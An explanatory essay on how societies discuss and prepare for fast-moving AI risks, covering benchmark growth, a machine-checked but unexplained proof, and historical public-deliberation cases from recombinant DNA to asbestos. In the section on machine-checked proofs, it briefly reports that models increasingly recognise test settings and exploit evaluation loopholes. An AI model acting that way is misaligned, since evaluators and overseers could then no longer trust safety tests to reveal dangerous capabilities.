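# How societies discuss and prepare for AI risks that outpace human understanding

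## What does it mean for AI risks to outpace human understanding?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, prove theorems and work for hours on a task without supervision, and they gained most of these abilities within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market, come from wide use rather than from any one failure. Much of the concern centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, pose an added difficulty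 because their makers cannot recall them.

A risk outpaces understanding when the people who would have to respond to it do not know enough, soon enough, to respond well. This can happen for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Capabilities may change faster than institutions learn about them. Nobody may be able to fully follow how a system works or check what it produces. Or the knowledge may exist, but only a few people have it. A faster legislature would be better able to keep up with new capabilities, but it would not make the systems easier to understand. A disclosure law is of little use when the developer does not understand the system either.

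All of them matter for societal preparedness, which is the ability of institutions and the public to notice a danger, decide what to do and do it in time. Officials and experts could try to do this on everyone's behalf. Those who want the public involved usually mean either public dialogue or public deliberation. Public dialogue is any organised two-way discussion between the public and those who make or govern a technology. Public deliberation is a more demanding form of dialogue in which participants study evidence, weigh reasons together and reach recommendations.

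### Capabilities that move faster than institutions

The pace is easiest to see in benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their models. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, because models were already close to full marks on older tests. The best model in their paper scored 8% on the full set. Twenty-two months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement by the AI company Anthropic of its new models. The two scores are not fully comparable, since the later model could use tools and the earlier ones could not, but tools do not account for a change of that size.

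The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work than exam questions are. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for the next best models in the same table, so a reader who had checked the leading score a few weeks earlier would have had a figure about half the new one.

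Lawmaking is slower than AI development. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force. Expert assessments also fall behind, even those that governments set up to keep track of AI. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues recorded gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a leading sign of progress in mathematics. By September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The February assessment was careful, but it was out of date within seven months. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities grow quickly while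 evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed.

Some researchers, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that benchmark scores show how quickly AI will affect society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates new methods from the products built on them, and both from adoption, which depends on people changing how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but infrequently, for a total of between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly forty years to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs. On this view, institutions have more time than the scores suggest, because they set the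 speed at which AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that tests measure whatever is easy to grade, so passing the bar exam does not show that a model can practise law.

The *Remote Labor Index* partly answers that last objection, though a freelance project with a clear brief is still tidier than most jobs. The argument about adoption seems strongest for harms that come from ordinary use, such as job losses. It is weaker for misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack does not have to wait for a hospital or a law firm to reorganise itself. The date when the capability first exists therefore matters much more for misuse.

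### Why people underestimate rapid growth

Understanding may lag behind AI risks partly because of how people extrapolate. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested this in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) by showing participants short series, as numbers or graphs, and asking them to extend the series by intuition. In one task, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, each value about 2.7 times the one before, and participants had to estimate its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000, but it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to answer with less than a tenth of the right value. The error grew with the rate of growth. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) then found that giving people more data points did not help either,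 which suggests that a steady supply of news may not correct the mistake.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found a more hopeful result in three studies in the United States in late March 2020, as coronavirus cases were multiplying. Participants tended to perceive the growth as linear. Instructing people to avoid that error raised their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing. It is not clear why instruction worked here but failed in 1975. The later participants were thinking about a process that was in the news every day and might make them ill, and shifting estimates in the right direction is also easier than making them accurate.

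People probably err in the same direction when they forecast AI progress. A score of 2.5% looks reassuring, and someone who expects it to rise by a few points a year will be badly wrong if it is multiplying. But the 1975 participants saw a series whose rule the experimenters had fixed, and nobody has fixed a rule for AI. The best score on the *Remote Labor Index* rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. Another such rise would take it past 600%, which is impossible, so growth must slow, and someone who had learned always to expect exponential growth would then overestimate future scores. The experiments also concern a single number, so they don't show how a benchmark score translates into harm.

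People can also misjudge the pace for reasons other than poor arithmetic. In October 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who follows AI closely, said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach and that humans and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the problem was solved five weeks later. Tao had no trend to extrapolate. He was judging what kind of idea the problem needed, and he had as much relevant knowledge as anyone alive.

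### Checked by machine, understood by nobody

People can fail to understand an AI system even when they have plenty of time. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting an enormous number of numerical parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. A person who inspects the parameters generally cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer. Simpler systems already cause similar problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from Epic, a medical software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. People could at least trace that failure to one of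 the tool's listed inputs.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clearer example, because the result is correct and the only difficulty is following it. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It had no accompanying paper and consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

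*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed in about a day that the proof was correct. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools found that the theorem at the end of the code was identical to Mathlib's statement, which rules out a proof of something subtly easier. Several separately written checkers then went through the exported proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran another set of checks on university servers. One covered nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no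 errors.

None of this explains the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its central inequality still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which is more than two hundred times shorter than the original and also passed every check. A specialist could conceivably read that much, but could read every line of a formal proof without understanding why it works.

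Two months earlier, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had centred a joint declaration on this distinction. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. They argued that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Colleagues would then discuss and simplify those ideas, sometimes for decades, until a student could learn them from a textbook. When an AI system delivers the solution directly, the ideas behind it may never reach anyone.

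Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematics passed this point long ago. The classification of finite simple groups, a major result of twentieth-century algebra, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. That is a fair point about individuals, but a human author understood each part of that proof when it was written. At the other extreme, De Toffoli and Duede hold that an argument that gives people no insight should not count as a proof.

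A mathematical result can be verified without being understood, and for the study of risk this matters more than the dispute over the word "proof". Verification was possible because mathematicians had agreed in advance, in unambiguous terms, on exactly what needed proving, and a small program could check each step regardless of who or what produced it. Most social risks don't meet these conditions. Nobody can write down in Lean that a model will not help a stranger make a pathogen, or that a labour market will absorb a new technology without lasting damage. Testers have to try the model out instead, and it may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

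Even in mathematics, a machine check can cover less than it appears to. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, which came as a written proof and a Lean proof. The two do not correspond, so the computer's approval of the Lean proof does not verify the written one. AI can also help people check proofs. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Torres notes, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Such help narrows the gap in understanding because mathematicians can judge for themselves whether an objection to a flagged page holds. It helps less when nobody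 can check the objection.

### Knowledge that only a few people hold

A gap in access is the most common kind, and it seems the easiest to close because somebody already has the answer. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep key details of their mathematical work private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. Portegies attributes such delays to commercial interest. Given the pace of the benchmarks above, outsiders who waited for the journal were studying a system that DeepMind had probably already improved on.

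Other restrictions exist for safety reasons. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while only organisations that apply and pass verification can use Claude Mythos 5.2. This makes misuse harder, but it also means that a journalist, a legislator's assistant or a member of a citizens' group who tries the public version will not see what the model can do in the areas where the danger is greatest.

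So more openness does not always solve a gap in access. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography. Publishing those details could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. But when the public cannot see the evidence, it has to rely on someone else's account, and here the first accounts came from the two companies that had found the weaknesses.

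## How did societies come to grips with earlier technologies they did not understand?

Genetic engineering and nanotechnology, like AI, began with most of the relevant knowledge in a few laboratories. When other people objected, officials and scientists tended to assume that the objectors did not know the facts and that a better explanation would win them over. Social scientists call this assumption the deficit model. It went out of favour partly because, as *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) argues, experts who face scientific uncertainty rely to some extent on their own values, which are no more valid than anyone else's. Officials who go ahead without public support also risk boycotts, disruption and distrust.

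In Britain the change followed the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to announce that the disease had probably spread to people. The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Robert May, came to favour showing the public "the full messy process" by which scientists reach conclusions, according to a paper from IIED, a development research institute in London. In 2000 a House of Lords committee described a "crisis of trust" and recommended more openness. Rowe and colleagues observe that officials now worried about a deficit of trust rather than a deficit of knowledge. A government that consults people mainly to win back their trust may have no intention of changing its plans.

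Some places had begun to involve the public long before BSE, and one of the earliest attempts is still among the most successful.

### The Cambridge review board, 1976–77

Recombinant DNA techniques join genetic material from different organisms. Cook's *The Biology Business* recounts that in 1974 eleven prominent scientists asked their colleagues to pause such work until they had agreed on safety rules, and that researchers drafted recommendations the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory, and he called a public hearing for June 23. On the same day, the National Institutes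 of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released national safety guidelines.

The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it by another three months. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the scientists were the ones in dispute, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds. Instead he picked nine residents, none of whom did research in the field. They included a nun who worked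 for a hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm the city's public health. The members met twice a week for about four months and, according to Cambridge Day (2026), ran their hearings like a jury trial. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. The board agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra conditions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson they were impressed with the board's work.

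On February 7, 1977, the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none, with support even from Vellucci, who had wanted a ban. Laboratories had to write safety manuals, train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses among workers and accept a community representative on their safety committees. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The council also created a permanent committee, which still exists, to review and inspect the research. In 1980 the councillors called the residents' board back to study commercial manufacturing, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*.

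Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. The rules did not drive the industry away, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would probably have attracted it anyway. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked with recombinant DNA in those years, raised a more serious criticism. He told the Crimson that people worried almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Sullivan had likewise instructed the board to consider containment, monitoring and accidents.

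### Experts for Congress and lay panels for Denmark

The United States Congress had already chosen a different remedy for its own lack of knowledge when it founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects, wanted and unwanted, to inform decisions about it. Congress wanted "early indications" of both kinds of effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congressional committees requested studies, professional analysts carried them out, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies. By 1995 the office had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million. Over its lifetime it produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and similar publications, according to the Foundation for American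 Innovation's *Fact Sheet*.

Reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) covered subjects from energy to medicine, so the office reached no single conclusion, and Congress did not have to respond to any of them. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* says the reports only occasionally had a clear effect in Congress. In 1995 the new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink government, stopped the funding, and the office closed on September 29. Republican senators argued that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* traces similar complaints back to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the OTA was still a proposal. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the closure a "largely symbolic" saving, which seems right because the sum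 was a tiny part of federal spending.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it again. It has instead expanded similar work at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The OTA consulted many outside experts and interest groups, but the legislators who ordered its studies could also end its funding.

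In Denmark, ordinary citizens also took part in technology assessment. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, developed the consensus conference in 1987. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the idea to American conferences in 1977 at which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes replaced the experts with a panel of lay people chosen by lot. They wanted to show policymakers how a new technology would fit into society and to start an informed public debate.

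The board usually held a conference several months before parliament had to deal with the issue, according to *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia article. The lay members framed the questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. After hearing the answers, they wrote a report together and looked for wording everyone could accept. On the third day they presented it to the experts, the press and an audience. The experts could correct factual errors but, by the board's own account on the Co-Intelligence Institute website, had no influence on the panel's opinions. Members of parliament then received the report.

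Parliament did not have to answer the panel, so the panel's influence varied. After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund the genetic engineering of animals in a research programme, though the sequence alone does not prove that the panel changed anyone's mind. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* and concluded that public participation should assist decision-making, not substitute for it. According to Participedia, the board held more than 20 conferences before the Danish government dissolved it in 2011. The board lasted about as long as the OTA and ended in much the same way, but a private foundation has carried on its work since then.

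Britain borrowed the method in November 1994, when a lay panel met in London to discuss plant biotechnology. The timing was good because, as the Open University's *Consensus conferences* points out, genetically modified (GM) crops had not yet become a national controversy. But the organisers never made clear how the panel's conclusions would feed into government policy, and nine years later the country held a far larger debate on much the same subject.

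### GM Nation?

By 2003 British shops had withdrawn GM tomato paste, campaigners had attacked trial fields and scientists had quarrelled in public over the safety of GM potatoes. The government had been running farm-scale trials since 1998 to find out how crops engineered to tolerate weedkillers affected wildlife. An advisory commission recommended a national debate in 2001, and ministers agreed the next year. They pledged to take account of the public's views as well as their experts' advice, and to publish a response (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

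An independent steering board ran the debate while other teams reviewed the science and the economics. Nine workshops in November 2002, eight of them for people with no previous involvement, helped frame the questions. The main debate ran from June 3 to July 18, 2003. About 20,000 people attended more than 600 public meetings, which were open to anyone, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires. Because people with strong opinions were the most likely to attend, the organisers also recruited a separate group of 77 people who roughly reflected the population. They met in small groups, researched the subject on their own for two weeks and then met again.

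The steering board reported that people were generally uneasy about GM and that few wanted commercial growing to start soon. Just over half of those in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, while the 77 preferred to delay the crops rather than abandon them. According to Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*, the 77 became more convinced of some benefits over their two weeks of study, notably in medicine, but also more worried about the risks. This counts against the deficit model, because learning more should have reduced their caution if ignorance had been its main cause.

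Rowe and colleagues evaluated the debate. The steering board appointed them late and could not pay them, and they received the board's list of objectives only after the first workshop. They judged the debate by those objectives, by what participants said they wanted from it, and by criteria from earlier research such as representativeness, early involvement and influence on policy. Participants had mostly enjoyed the events and thought them fair, but they were more negative about GM food than the rest of the country. The evaluators' survey of 1,363 people, presented in Ipsos' *GM Food*, found 36% against it, 13% in favour and 39% neither. Polls had put opposition at 56% that February and 46% in June, so it was falling nationally during the months when the meetings gave an impression of deep hostility.

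In November 2003 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called Britain's public debate on GM crops "an opportunity missed". In its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), the committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". Participants needed the scientific and economic reviews and the results of the farm trials, but these came out too late to help them.

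On March 9, 2004, Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape from the trials and would accept GM maize under conditions. She based these decisions on the trials and on the scientific advisers' reading of them. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that when the opposition spokesman John Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett replied that nobody had intended a referendum. The evaluators found that the debate had only a minor influence. People who had wanted a delay got one on March 31, when Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow the maize, dropped its plans. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reports that the company did so because the government's constraints made the crop uneconomic.

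### Nanotechnology before the products

British scientists did not want to repeat this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In a 2004 report, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public dialogue while the field was still young. Pidgeon (2004), one of the evaluators of GM Nation?, cited the report in a talk and warned against confusing interest groups with the public.

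The best-known result was NanoJury UK, in 2005. A nanotechnology centre at the University of Cambridge convened it with Greenpeace, the Guardian and researchers at Newcastle University. A small group of residents in Halifax, in northern England, heard from witnesses over several weeks that summer. They supported public spending on nanotechnology for health and renewable energy, and asked for products containing manufactured nanoparticles to be safety-tested and plainly labelled. The convenors could publicise these recommendations but not carry them out, and it is hard to trace any particular policy to the jury.

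Unlike those in Halifax, the organisers of a later exercise had a decision to make, though the technology was still at an early stage. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which distributes public money for research, held workshops with members of the public before deciding which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. It then drew on their views in its call for proposals.

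### Timing, questions and replies

| Case | When it took place | Who set the question | What the decision-maker owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board | Before Harvard built the laboratory | City council and city manager | No formal reply, but the moratorium forced a decision |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Depended on the request | Committees of Congress | Nothing |
| Danish consensus conferences | Usually months before parliament took up the issue | Board chose the topic, panel framed the questions | Nothing |
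| GM Nation? | After years of trials and controversy | Government set the terms, workshops shaped the questions | A published response |
| Nanotechnology dialogues | Before most products existed | Organisers | Usually nothing |

Meeting early did not by itself give participants much influence. The British panel of 1994 and the Halifax jury both met early, but neither had a clear way to affect a decision. A promise to reply did not guarantee influence either. After GM Nation? the government replied as promised, but it based its reply on trials it had started five years before the debate. In Cambridge the moratorium was due to expire, so the council had to act once the report arrived. The board had also spent four months on exactly the question the councillors needed to settle.

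The choice of question also mattered. A narrow question helped the Cambridge board finish its work, but it left out deliberate misuse. In GM Nation?, the government separated the public debate from the reviews of science and economics, which participants found unhelpful because their worries did not fit these divisions.

Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, argued in the Observer in 2026 that Cambridge offers a "third path" for AI, between reckless acceleration and prohibition, MIT News reports. The precedent is encouraging about what residents can learn in a few months, but less helpful on enforcement. The council could stop work at Harvard because the laboratory was in Cambridge, but no city can stop a company from training a model elsewhere. The board could also start from published federal guidelines, and scientists on both sides were willing to testify publicly. Much of the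 evidence about the most capable AI models, by contrast, belongs to the companies that make them.

### Is it a waste to debate the future?

The earlier a society discusses a technology, the more it has to guess about. In 2007 the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethicists were guessing far too much about nanotechnology. The physicist Richard Jones explains Nordmann's reasoning in *Against nanoethics*, on the blog Soft Machines. A typical argument starts with an "if", for example that molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, might be possible. It then concludes that the world must prepare for an age of abundance and adjust its economies. This drops the "if" and treats a mere possibility as a reason to act now. Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people should not waste on incredible futures while current developments need attention.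 Debating such futures can also make them seem more credible than they are, which helps anyone trying to raise money for them.

Michelfelder, in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, recalls that in 2003 Peter Singer and others warned that ethical research was falling behind the science of nanotechnology. By 2009, Nordmann and Arie Rip thought ethical research had run too far ahead of the science. In a passage that Grunwald quotes, they complained that devices that could read thoughts were getting attention at the expense of incremental developments that mattered more.

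Two related schools of thought defend looking ahead. Anticipatory governance, which the political scientist David Guston did much to develop, builds a society's capacity to steer a technology while it still can, through foresight, public engagement and social research alongside the science. Responsible innovation asks researchers and funders to consider possible effects, question their own assumptions, listen to outsiders and change course when needed. Advocates of both compare several plausible futures to see which present choices would hold up across them, and say that this is not prediction. Brey (2012) adds that some speculation is unavoidable, because many of the devices and uses an ethicist would assess do not exist yet at the research stage. Waiting for them runs into the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become known.

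GM Nation? supports the case for starting early, since by 2003 the public had taken sides and the trials that would decide the matter were nearly over. The Halifax jury gives Nordmann some support, because its members could do little about distant possibilities and their most practical requests concerned nanoparticles that manufacturers were already putting into products. The Cambridge case supports both sides. The board met before the laboratory existed, as advocates of anticipation would want, but it made progress by ignoring the monsters the mayor had warned about and studying containment rules for experiments that Harvard was about to begin.

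Nordmann's advice works, however, only if someone can tell an incredible future from one that has not arrived yet. Deliberate misuse received almost no attention in Cambridge in 1976. Fifty years later, the *International AI Safety Report* lists help with biological weapons among the risks of AI.

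## Does responding later cost more?

Nordmann wanted people to focus on current developments, but it may be too late to do much about a danger once it is current. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and users depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

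Advocates of early action tend to cite the second half of the dilemma, but the first half is a reason to wait. Collingridge himself wanted developers to introduce technologies in small steps, with flexible designs and many separate decision-makers, so that people could find mistakes quickly and afford to correct them. He recommended this over both strict precaution and patience, and advised against technologies that developers could not introduce this way.

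### Three ways that delay raises the cost

How much harm a late response adds depends on how the harm grows during the delay. Some harms grow exponentially. If a harm doubles every d days and people respond D days later than they could have, it will be 2^(D/d) times as large when they act. With a doubling time of one week, a delay of four weeks multiplies the harm by 16, and a delay of eight weeks multiplies it by 256. Other harms accumulate steadily, so eight weeks of delay add twice as much harm as four. A technology may also become entrenched. Delay then makes almost no difference until some threshold, perhaps the day an industry settles on a technical standard, and a large difference afterwards.

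The first wave of coronavirus in Britain is an example of exponential growth. The government advised people to keep their distance on March 16, 2020, and imposed a lockdown on March 23. In November 2025 the public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Modelling suggests that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* puts the reduction at 48%, from roughly 48,000 deaths to 25,000. The Inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had introduced restrictions while there were fewer cases.

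Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, object that the Covid Inquiry presented a hypothetical scenario as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading in early March, or about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They add that many people had cut back on travel and social contact before March 23, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the law from that of voluntary caution. Britain's statistics regulator criticised the report's executive summary for hiding the uncertainty. The Inquiry admitted that the word "established" had been too definitive but did not withdraw the 23,000 figure.

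These are good reasons to doubt the exact number but weaker reasons to doubt the direction of the effect, since cutting contact earlier, while infections are multiplying, means fewer people catch the virus in that wave. Heneghan and Jefferson's point about voluntary caution also shows a limit of the formula. People who see a danger growing change their behaviour, which slows the growth before any government acts. The estimate covers only the first wave, and the BBC notes that the Inquiry did not suggest an earlier lockdown would have lowered the UK's total of 227,000 deaths.

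The harm from asbestos built up steadily. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the earliest account of the danger to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Around 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused it. The Netherlands did not ban the material until 1993. A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 victims, nearly two-thirds of the 52,600 that the Dutch authorities expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. By that estimate, each of the 28 years of delay added an average of about 1,200 victims and 1.5 billion guilders in costs.

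The Dutch figures cover only the damage. A full comparison would subtract the benefits of asbestos, such as fireproofing and brake linings, and the cost of replacing it in 1965. Gee and Greenberg say that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and for some much earlier.

The delay arose partly because the harm stayed hidden as it built up. Mesothelioma appeared on average about 40 years after a person first breathed asbestos dust. Companies could therefore say that their factories were much cleaner than the ones that had made current patients ill, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades.

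Nuclear power is a documented case of entrenchment. In the early 1950s the United States Navy chose reactors cooled with ordinary water for its submarines, and American companies then adapted the design for power stations. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research by the economist Kevin Bryan on how these early choices, based on military criteria rather than safety or efficiency in generating power, kept the industry on one path. Every new plant gave engineers and suppliers more experience with the same design, which made the alternatives less attractive. Most of the world's power reactors still use ordinary water. The Dutch study could estimate a cost for asbestos, but nobody can do the same here because nobody knows whether another type of reactor would have been safer or cheaper.

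Something similar could happen with AI in schools. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools rely on large language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

### Forgotten precautions

The Covid and asbestos cases are both disasters, which people remember and investigate more than precautions that turned out to be needless. If needless precautions are common, a list of disasters makes early action look better than it is. The European Environment Agency had this problem with its collection of studies on early warnings, which includes the asbestos study. Every case in the first volume, from 2001, was a danger that authorities had been slow to act on. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but received none they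 considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, from the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On their scale, borrowed from climate science, high confidence begins at 67%.

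Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In other cases, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or removing one risk would have created another.

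All four genuine false alarms were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided that the country should plant more maize because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest. In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. In the fourth case, the Food and Drug Administration was long reluctant to let producers irradiate food to kill bacteria. Even this did little harm to consumers, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

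Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics of regulation have dismissed many real dangers as imaginary, but it doesn't show how often precautions are needless, because its 88 cases came from complaints rather than from a list of all the precautions governments have taken. Their test also favors regulators, because it doesn't count overreactions to real but small risks, or unsettled cases that may later prove to be false alarms.

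Nuclear power shows what the test can miss. Graham, one of the critics whose cases Hansen and Tickner reviewed, argued that the United States became more dependent on fossil fuels because it stopped building nuclear plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner did not count this case as a false alarm. They pointed out that the government had never formally banned new plants, that a major accident was a real possibility and that high costs had already put buyers off. Those are fair points about the causes, but they do not settle whether the country would have been better off with more reactors.

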